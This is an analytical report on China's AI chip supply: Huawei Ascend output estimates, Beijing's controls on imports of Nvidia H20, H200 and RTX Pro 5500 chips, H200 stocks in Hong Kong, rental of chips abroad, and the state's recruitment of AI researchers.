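Huawei does not publish its output. Epoch AI's median estimate is 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. It built the 2026 figure by asking how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
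| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total is consistent with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. That report gives the total only limited support, because the largest item in the table comes from a press report of Huawei's plans rather than from data on memory production. Both totals may partly reflect what Huawei hoped to make.

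Some published figures count dies instead of chips. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. At two dies per 910C or 950, that would be enough for about 800,000 chips, well below Epoch AI's estimate.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Its output would still equal about a third of China's official total AI computing power, which converts to 2.6 million H100s.

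Chinese chipmakers look stronger when measured by market share. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that the two companies are set to dominate sales for AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who forecast a 90% Chinese share. But Chinese companies' share also rises when Nvidia sells less in China, even if they make no more chips. Market share also excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A share based on the number of chips sold would overstate Chinese chips' share of computing power if the remaining foreign chips were faster.

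### Training models or only running them

Practitioners at the World AI Conference repeatedly told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones, and one described them as "less than H100". The specifications support this assessment. At 8-bit precision, the Ascend 950DT computes about half as fast as the H100, and Nvidia has introduced two newer generations since the H100, Blackwell and Rubin. However, the 950DT's memory is about as fast as the H100's, and memory speed often matters more than computing speed for decode, the stage when a model generates its output.

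Chinese companies now run leading models on Ascend chips. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the production code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on them (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek says the chips already handle large numbers of real users. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the system typically begins to answer after 277 milliseconds and writes about 138 tokens a second, which is fast enough for almost any chatbot.

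DeepSeek also reports that each chip can process about 930,000 input tokens a second, but this includes input the system had already processed and stored from earlier requests, which made up 97.2% of the total. Each chip processed only 26,000 new tokens a second, and dividing this by the remaining 2.8% gives the larger number. Reusing stored work is a legitimate way to save money, but it makes the larger number a poor measure of the chip's speed.

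There is less evidence that the chips can be used for training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a team from Huawei and several research institutes in Shenzhen used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Post-training teaches an already trained model to follow instructions and perform particular tasks. The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, which is harder than running the model but takes far less computing than the initial training that DeepSeek had already done. The account comes from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in Huawei's success.

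Triolo says that another developer, Zhipu, trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascend chips, so training on them is possible. He does not say how many chips Zhipu used or how long the training took. Graylin found that frontier training still relied mostly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies reach through partners abroad. Triolo expected companies such as Moonshot to use Huawei chips first for running models, fine-tuning and spare training work, and to move their main training runs only once the Atlas 950 was proven or Nvidia's chips had become too hard to get. The November 2026 American rule on foreign data centres has made it much more likely that Nvidia's chips will become too hard to get.

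### Cheaper electricity and approved suppliers

Beijing has told companies to avoid some Nvidia chips and tries to make Chinese ones more attractive. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Internet companies had complained about the cost of switching, because Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work.

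A 50% discount more than covers that difference, since a data centre that uses 1.4 times as much electricity at half the price pays 30% less for it. But electricity costs little compared with the chips. The discount resolves companies' complaint about electricity costs, but it is too small to persuade them to rewrite their software for a slower chip.

Approved purchasing lists probably matter more in the public sector. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that MIIT had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to a list of approved technology suppliers for the first time. Government agencies and state-owned companies use the list to guide their purchases. Being listed gives both chipmakers customers who care less about chip speed than frontier laboratories do and who will probably keep buying even if Nvidia's chips become easier to get.

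### Did export controls backfire?

Critics of US export controls argue that the controls created the industry they were meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip development sped up as the controls tightened, and Jin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that restrictions encouraged Chinese substitutes. Other causes, such as the worldwide AI boom, could explain this correlation, but the critics' explanation is plausible because Chinese companies had little reason to accept slower chips and unfamiliar software while they could buy Nvidia's. Even in 2024, they legally received about a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

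According to AsiaOne, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 but, after the November rule, is considering moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was already committed to self-reliance. The government set up its national chip fund in 2014, and Jin and colleagues note that the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 made technological self-reliance a national priority. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 three years before Washington imposed controls on China as a whole. But earlier American sanctions did strengthen the policy. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and Triolo, recalls that in 2018, weeks after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE, Xi told scientists that China could not buy or beg for core technologies. The state wanted a chip industry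 regardless of the controls, but the controls gave private companies a reason to buy Chinese chips.

The restrictions also made the chips worse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates from the companies' plans that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. With EUV machines, foreign memory and open access to TSMC, Huawei could make better chips and far more of them, though it would also have to compete with Nvidia for buyers in China.

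US export controls have slowed China's access to computing power for frontier training, but they have also made Nvidia lose customers who may never come back. Whether the controls have backfired therefore depends on their purpose. Graylin thinks the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

The November rule sent Chinese companies to domestic suppliers, but it also closed a route that had let some Chinese chip designers use advanced factories abroad without individual export licences. TSMC suspended some of these designers' orders and steered the designers towards manufacturing processes more than a decade old. AsiaOne's sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, because Chinese factories cannot make enough chips to replace those the cloud companies are losing.

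## How Beijing controls purchases of foreign chips

Chinese AI companies would buy the chips they lack from Nvidia. In November 2026, people in the trade told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same raw speed as an H100, so that stock would equal about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. But orders for Nvidia chips can take business from Huawei or Cambricon, and Chinese chipmakers need demanding customers to pay for new factories and find the faults in their software.

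Beijing has controlled purchases of foreign chips case by case and mostly in private. Officials summon companies or ask what they plan to buy, and customs officers enforce their decisions at the border. The government has published hardly any of its instructions, so most accounts come from anonymous sources speaking to Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and The Information.

### Pressure against the H20

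In July 2025, Nvidia said Washington would let it sell the H20 in China again. On 31 July, the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, hidden functions that could track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, and the CAC published no technical evidence. The regulator correctly pointed out that American lawmakers wanted location tracking in exported chips.

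In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that officials had also taken offence at US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's televised remark that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*, Beijing maintained that Chinese chips could now match the H20, and some sources thought it was seeking leverage in trade talks.

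The pressure worked, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had also told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia card designed to comply with US rules. Companies gave up this card easily. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that they had shown little interest in it because they hoped Washington would soon allow a better chip.

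### State-funded data centres

Beijing has been strictest with data centres built with public money. In August 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that publicly owned computing centres had to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. In November, Reuters reported that new guidance required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

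Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, so the guidance could cover a large part of the industry. Reuters could not establish whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The Information reported in the same month that regulators had also stopped ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, from using Nvidia chips in new data centres.

State-funded data centres are an easy place for Beijing to start restricting foreign chips. Many already lack customers, so using slower chips often does them little harm. The restriction also guarantees sales for Chinese chipmakers without forcing DeepSeek or Alibaba to train their best models on unfamiliar hardware.

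### The H200 in 2026: a ban, then a ration

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales made the dilemma harder, because the H200 is far better for training than the H20. Reuters reported that officials held urgent meetings and considered requiring companies that bought H200s to also buy Chinese chips in a set ratio. Such a quota would work like an import tax paid to Chinese chipmakers, since companies would have to buy Ascends to get the Nvidia chips they wanted. It is unclear whether officials ever fixed a ratio.

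The government first blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officers had been instructed not to let H200s in, and that officials had told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary. Reports that week also mentioned an exception for "special circumstances", such as university research. Tom's Hardware noted that the vague wording left companies some hope. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by then, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

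About two weeks later, Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reports that by mid-May Washington had licensed sales to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips.

One obstacle was that the chips had to pass through the United States. American law does not allow a tax on exports, so the Trump administration collects its 25% share as an import tariff when the chips enter the country. Sources told Reuters that Chinese officials feared someone might tamper with the chips there.

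In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for running models. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August.

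Ten thousand H200s could train the model in the earlier example in less than three weeks, but they would add little to the capacity a company like ByteDance needs to serve its users. The size of the shipments therefore fits the policy The Information described, which lets leading developers train on Nvidia chips while most of the demand for running models goes to Chinese suppliers.

### Why the chips went to Hong Kong

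James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that another of Beijing's conditions for the August deliveries was that most of each company's allowance stay outside the mainland. The Next Web says the purpose was to protect Chinese chipmakers, and that regulators let companies send the chips to Hong Kong.

Hong Kong suits this arrangement because it is part of China but has its own customs border. It already handles more than half of China's chip imports, worth about $124 billion between January and May 2026. If a company installs H200s in a Hong Kong data centre, its engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen can use them remotely. The chips would not appear in official figures as imports into the mainland, and mainland data centres would still need Chinese chips.

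Most of the chips do not seem to have reached a data centre. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the 600,000 H200s are in storage, awaiting shipment to the mainland. The ministries responsible for import approval, MIIT and the NDRC, did not answer Reuters' questions.

Electricity may be part of the reason. The Tom's Hardware article *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes Hong Kong as unable to power the chips. With their servers and cooling, 600,000 H200s would draw roughly 800 megawatts, or about a twelfth of Hong Kong's peak electricity demand. Finding that much spare power and floor space in such a crowded city would take years, so permission to keep chips in Hong Kong may be of little use to a company that needs computing power now.

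### Licensed, shipped and admitted

Reports have put the number of chips Washington licensed at either 272,000 or 879,868. Both figures come from the same Commerce Department records, which Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November 2026, and the larger one is the total. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) states that Nvidia and its American rival AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000.

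The smaller figure covers only four buyers: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's report, puts Tencent's share at 150,000 and Alibaba's at 75,000, which leaves 47,000 for Baidu and BYD. Bloomberg singled out the four because the Pentagon lists them as linked to the Chinese military. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also highlights this link. According to ServerNews, three of the four were not on the list when they received their licences.

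Bloomberg had reported a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, and the Financial Times 100,000. Tencent's figure in the records, 150,000, exceeds both, possibly because Tencent held separate licences for Nvidia and AMD chips. Alibaba asked for 950,000 and received permission for 75,000, the limit Bloomberg had reported.

A licence only permits a sale. The records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July a senior US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, still described the quantity that had reached the mainland and Hong Kong as trivial, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026), so larger shipments must have come later.

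| Stage | Number of chips | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested by Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million | US government records |
| Licensed by Washington by May 2026 | 879,868 | US government records |
| Held in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 | Two anonymous sources |
| Admitted to the mainland | Probably tens of thousands | Anonymous sources, who mention about 10,000 for each of several companies |

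The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At the price of about $27,000 per chip that Reuters had reported earlier, that is about 90,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter do not make up the difference, because ServerNews' figures suggest they were no more than about $1 billion.

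Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold, or some may have come through other dealers. The sources may also have misjudged the size of the stock. The licence total is reliable, but the 600,000 figure is best treated as a rough and possibly inflated estimate.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why, but Nvidia would have an obvious reason to stop if its customers could not get the previous shipments through customs.

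### An exception for the RTX Pro 5500

While H200s were piling up in Hong Kong, Beijing was considering whether to allow purchases of another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500. Nvidia launched this graphics card for powerful desktop computers in September 2026, and it is slow enough to meet US export rules. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* cites two people who said the government had signalled it could let some companies buy the card. MIIT had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report how many they wanted, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).

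By 20 October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each, Stan reports, citing Reuters. Orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million. *중, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) reports that The Information put the total above ten million in early December. It is unclear whether MIIT has formally approved any of these orders, but companies would be unlikely to order on this scale if they expected a refusal.

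Nvidia cannot supply close to that number. One of Stan's sources expected buyers to receive 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, and another estimated that Nvidia could make at most three million cards in 2027 for all its customers worldwide. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives a figure of 1%, or tens of thousands of cards, but this covers only deliveries up to early 2027. The order totals are also a poor measure of demand, because buyers who expect a supplier to ration its product often ask for more than they need, and some may be ordering for the same final customer.

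The companies told suppliers that they would mainly use the cards for inference, which Beijing had wanted to reserve for Chinese chips. If the orders go through, MIIT will have relaxed the policy that The Information described in July. The most likely reason is the shortage of Chinese chips, which Huawei acknowledged in the same month as MIIT's enquiry.

According to 정, early tests at ByteDance and elsewhere showed that large numbers of the cards, linked together, can also do the initial training of small models. The cards have less memory than data-centre chips and use more electricity for the same work, so training a frontier model on them would be slow and expensive.

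### Renting chips abroad

Beijing's import rules apply to chips that enter the mainland. Until November 2026, a company could avoid them by renting Nvidia chips in another country. It could, for example, send its data to a data centre in Malaysia and receive the finished model over the internet. As TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains, renting also let the company use processors that US law barred it from buying.

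Renting suited Beijing fairly well because developers could train on Nvidia's newest chips without the government having to let those chips into Chinese data centres. But it left developers dependent on foreign suppliers and on American tolerance, which ended with the November rule on foreign data centres.

The best documented supplier is Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the scandal that preceded that rule. Reuters obtained 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia : des contrats chinois de 13,3 Md$ révélés* (2026) reports that the approvals record $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia equipment that Washington bars companies from selling to China.

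Some of the largest transactions involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. In March 2025, the documents recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computer systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each system in the order cost about $3.5 million, roughly the price of one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If the systems were such racks, the order covered about 32,000 chips, with as much computing power as about 70,000 H100s. That would be about seven times the computing power of the 10,000 H200s that each large internet company reportedly received as its ration.

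The documents do not identify every final user, or show that anyone delivered equipment to China or that Chinese companies used the computing power they had paid to reserve. On 23 November, the US government nevertheless blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex, citing a risk that they would divert advanced hardware to unauthorised users. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted chips in breach of US rules, and Megaspeed also denies illegal diversion.

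Renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia was generally lawful when the companies signed these contracts, but moving the same chips to China required a licence. Large payments from Alibaba to Megaspeed would be expected in either case.

### The grey market

Some foreign chips reach the mainland through unofficial dealers. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, but gave no figure. Nobody has a reliable count because the trade is secret and each chip may pass through several companies.

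Prices give some idea of how scarce the chips are. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, a mainland dealer was asking more than six million yuan (about $880,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a server with newer Blackwell chips. These are asking prices that one person described to Reuters, and buyers may have paid less.

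EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) reports a firmer price from a university's procurement result of 21 October, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $64,000) each. This is more than twice the price Reuters reported for Nvidia's own sales to China. The university bought the cards during the import restrictions, which fits the reported exception for research but does not show how they entered the country.

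If Beijing let the chips stocked in Hong Kong into the mainland, these prices would probably collapse. Its import policy and American export controls are therefore both partly responsible for the dealers' profits.

### Protection, security or bargaining

Lutnick said in May 2026 that China's leaders were restricting purchases of foreign chips because they were "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". He had an interest in blaming Beijing for Nvidia's lost sales, but his explanation fits most of Beijing's decisions. Beijing has been strictest with state-funded data centres, where it can direct demand most easily, and most lenient about training, where Chinese chips are weakest.

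The main objection to the protection explanation is that Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so it would lose few sales today if Beijing let in H200s. Protection makes more sense as a policy for later years. Huawei and its suppliers are building factories and will need customers for their output in 2028, and a company that fills its data centres with Nvidia chips in 2026 will keep writing software for them. A government with this aim would still let in some foreign chips during a shortage, provided companies did not come to rely on them in the long term. The RTX Pro 5500 meets that condition because it is a stopgap that Nvidia can supply only in small numbers.

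Beijing's fear of depending on foreign chips is hard to separate from its wish to protect domestic chipmakers, because a domestic chip industry is also its remedy for dependence. Washington gave it good reason to worry by blocking the H20 in April 2025, allowing it again within months, and then cutting off access to rented chips in November 2026. But chips already bought keep working after export rules change, so a country that expects to lose its supply might be expected to stockpile them, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory. The chips in Hong Kong could serve as a stockpile, since Beijing could admit them at any time, but there is no evidence that officials planned this.

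The narrower fear of tampering explains less of Beijing's policy. It would account for the dislike of the detour through the United States, and perhaps for the easier attitude to the RTX Pro 5500, which needs no special licence and so presumably no detour. But officials who believed that H200s contained backdoors would probably not let ByteDance and Tencent train models on 20,000 of them. Network links would also expose a compromised chip in Hong Kong to many of the same risks as one in Shenzhen. The concern may be sincere for government and military systems, where even a small risk matters, and still not explain the policy towards private companies.

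Bargaining with Washington could explain some of the timing. Tom's Hardware suggested in January that the customs block might be a way to win concessions before Trump's visit to Beijing. Chinese officials had also seen Washington offer the much better H200 a few months after they turned companies away from the H20. Nvidia's lobbying is at least as good an explanation for that offer, but Beijing may have concluded that refusing the H20 helped bring it about.

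Trump's visit in May 2026, when he brought Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is evidence against this reading. If Beijing had been saving its approval as a concession, that was the time to offer it, but the chips stayed out for another three months and then arrived in small lots. Refusing to buy also puts little pressure on Washington as a whole, because the US government's 25% share of $2.4 billion is only $600 million and many American officials and analysts would rather the chips stayed in the US. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by TechRepublic, argues that every chip Nvidia sells to China is one fewer for American companies.

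Industrial protection, motivated partly by fear of dependence, therefore fits the record best. The loss of rented chips abroad has left leading developers with fewer ways to train on Nvidia hardware. Beijing can help them by admitting more of the chips in Hong Kong, and its response will test this explanation. If it admits enough for training but keeps out the rest, it is probably limiting imports to what Chinese factories cannot supply. If it releases all the chips soon after a trade deal, bargaining will look more important than it does now.

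## Training and recruiting AI researchers

Beijing has more control over its supply of researchers than over its supply of chips, because most of the researchers are educated in China. But a first degree and a doctorate together take about nine years, so students who began in 2023 will mostly finish in the early 2030s. The state is therefore also trying to bring back Chinese researchers from abroad and, with much less success, to attract foreigners.

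### From primary school to doctorate

The Ministry of Education approved the first undergraduate degrees in AI in 2019, at 35 universities. By 2024 more than 500 universities offered them. Leading universities have also opened separate AI colleges. Tsinghua University in Beijing opened one in 2024 under Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In March 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University each announced about 150 extra undergraduate places for AI and other national priorities.

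The number of degrees is a poor guide to the number of good researchers. Hundreds of universities had to find AI lecturers in the same few years that technology companies were hiring them. China's AI research workforce was also growing before most of these students graduated. The data company Dongbi estimates that it rose from under 10,000 people in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024 (cited in Zhang, 2025).

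AI teaching now starts in primary school. In late 2024 the Ministry of Education told schools to make basic AI education universal by 2030, and Beijing's city government has required at least eight hours a year since autumn 2025. A child who started school in Beijing that autumn will finish a first degree in about 2041. Eight hours a year may help people use AI at work, which AI Plus needs, but it will do little for frontier research this decade.

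In the 15th Five-Year Plan's chapter on education, science and talent, the government promises new research universities. It also says AI and chip degrees will be "unprecedentedly planned" (EUCLERA's translation), which in practice means approving them faster than usual. Institutions that take on major state research tasks are promised more student places. Because the government sets universities' postgraduate quotas, it can steer students towards chips and AI without persuading each university separately.

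The planners also want people to move more easily between universities and companies. They promise better rules for researchers who take leave to start a business or hold a paid second job, and they will open more state talent programmes to company staff. In 2022 the government had already chosen ten universities and eight companies to set up engineering colleges, where postgraduates have both university and company supervisors and spend long periods working at a company.

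### State-backed institutes

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the ministries of science and education. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Johnson, the institute works with Peking and Tsinghua universities on "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a person. It also helps run undergraduate classes at both universities and trains doctoral students jointly with several other universities.

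Zhu doubts that large language models will lead to general intelligence, and BIGAI favours systems that learn from little data. The institute therefore trains people for a different line of research from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an older institute that the city and the science ministry backed in 2018, has closer links to today's leading companies. In 2021 it built a very large model called Wu Dao. Tang Jie of Tsinghua, a founder of Zhipu, led the project, and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI, took part. Few Chinese researchers had then worked on a model of that size, so this is one of the clearer cases of state-funded research giving future company founders useful experience. Both founders might have succeeded without it, since Tang already had a strong group at Tsinghua and Yang had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon.

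### After the Thousand Talents programme

The Party launched the Thousand Talents programme in 2008 to recruit scientists from abroad, most of them Chinese. It offered money, laboratories and help with housing. From 2018, American prosecutors and universities investigated scientists who had hidden their links to the programme, and Chinese officials stopped mentioning it in public.

Its successors are harder to study. In August 2023 Reuters reported that Qiming, a programme under MIIT, had taken over part of the work. Qiming offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and home-purchase subsidies. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and government documents, and the government does not publish the names of recruits. The report focused mainly on semiconductors, so it is unclear how many AI researchers Qiming has hired.

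A fund for young scientists returning from abroad is more open. The National Natural Science Foundation set it up in 2021, and it typically pays 1 million to 3 million yuan towards research over three years. Applicants must be under 40, must normally have worked abroad for at least three years, and must give up their foreign job if they win funding.

Such grants are attractive to a young professor but small compared with what companies pay the best-known AI researchers. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The most prominent researchers to return to China recently have joined private companies. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI later that year.

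The best evidence on whether state recruitment works comes from a study of the youth branch of Thousand Talents. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023, *Science*) found that the programme attracted good scientists but not usually the very best. After returning, the recruits published more than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. The study covers science in general, but AI companies now compete for researchers much harder than employers in most other fields do.

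### The K visa

On 7 August 2025 the State Council (2025) changed the rules on foreigners' entry to create a K visa for young people in science and technology, available from 1 October. Times Higher Education's *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists* (2025) describes the visa as aimed at graduates of "renowned" universities in China or abroad. Applicants do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer or institution. According to an official notice, *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025), the K visa will offer more convenient terms than the 12 existing ordinary visa types for number of entries, validity and length of stay.

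Few people in China noticed the K visa until late September. According to Marketplace's *“China’s H-1B” talent visa gets praise abroad and backlash at home* (2025), public anger began after Indian media compared it to the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. President Trump had just announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B applications. The Diplomat's *China Wants to Attract More Young Foreign Talent. Nationalists Don’t* (2025) reports that hashtags on the K visa drew tens of millions of views on the social network Weibo, and attributes the anger to xenophobia, much of it towards Indians, and fear of unemployment.

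The second fear had some basis, since youth unemployment was already high and Firstpost reports that a record 12.2 million new graduates were due to join the job market in 2025. It also reports that in 2020, after a similar outcry, the government shelved a plan to let more foreigners live in China permanently.

This time the government went ahead but played down the visa's purpose. The Party-owned Global Times, quoted by StratNews Global, said the visa was for exchange and cooperation "rather than to simply provide a work permit". This may have calmed critics, but it also makes the visa less useful for recruitment, because researchers who want to move to China need a job there and the right to take it.

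The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. The figure comes from a study of researchers who published at a 2025 conference. They had submitted their papers before the K visa existed, so the figure shows how unattractive China was to foreigners before the visa, but not whether the visa has helped.

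### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

Two studies from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University trace the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's models. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, took the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of academic work that records where authors have studied and worked. Hoover published an update in June 2026, after two more DeepSeek papers.

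| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Credited authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

DeepSeek depends mostly, but not entirely, on people trained in China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in describing the company's model as the work of "a team entirely educated in China". The central group, the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, is more international than the rest. Only ten of them have purely Chinese careers on record, though missing records may explain some of the difference.

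The percentages are rough. OpenAlex can confuse people with common Chinese names when it matches papers to authors. The 2025 study places some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for them. It also describes a Wenfeng Liang who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. DeepSeek's founder has that name, but by all published accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. Such errors make the group look more international than it is. OpenAlex also misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing, which could make the group look less international than it is. Not every author is a researcher. The 197 people listed on the V3 paper included 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance.

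Both studies conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then loses them. Most of the DeepSeek authors who had been in America did end up in China, but that is to be expected in a sample of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Measuring how many Chinese researchers leave the United States requires a sample of those who were there.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The 10 included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, so even a few returns can matter a great deal.

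### Counting authors at NeurIPS

The 100 researchers came from a larger project that tracks authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The think tank MacroPolo sampled the 2019 and 2022 conferences. After MacroPolo closed, the Carnegie Endowment added the 2025 conference in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. All three rounds treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

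| NeurIPS | Work in the US | Work in China | First degree from China | Of those, work in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 29% | 37% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | 57% | 69% |

"Work" here includes postgraduate study. The last two columns make it possible to divide up China's gain since 2022. Multiplying them gives the share of all authors who took a first degree in China and now work there:

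- **2022:** 46% × 57% ≈ 26%
- **2025:** 57% × 69% ≈ 39%

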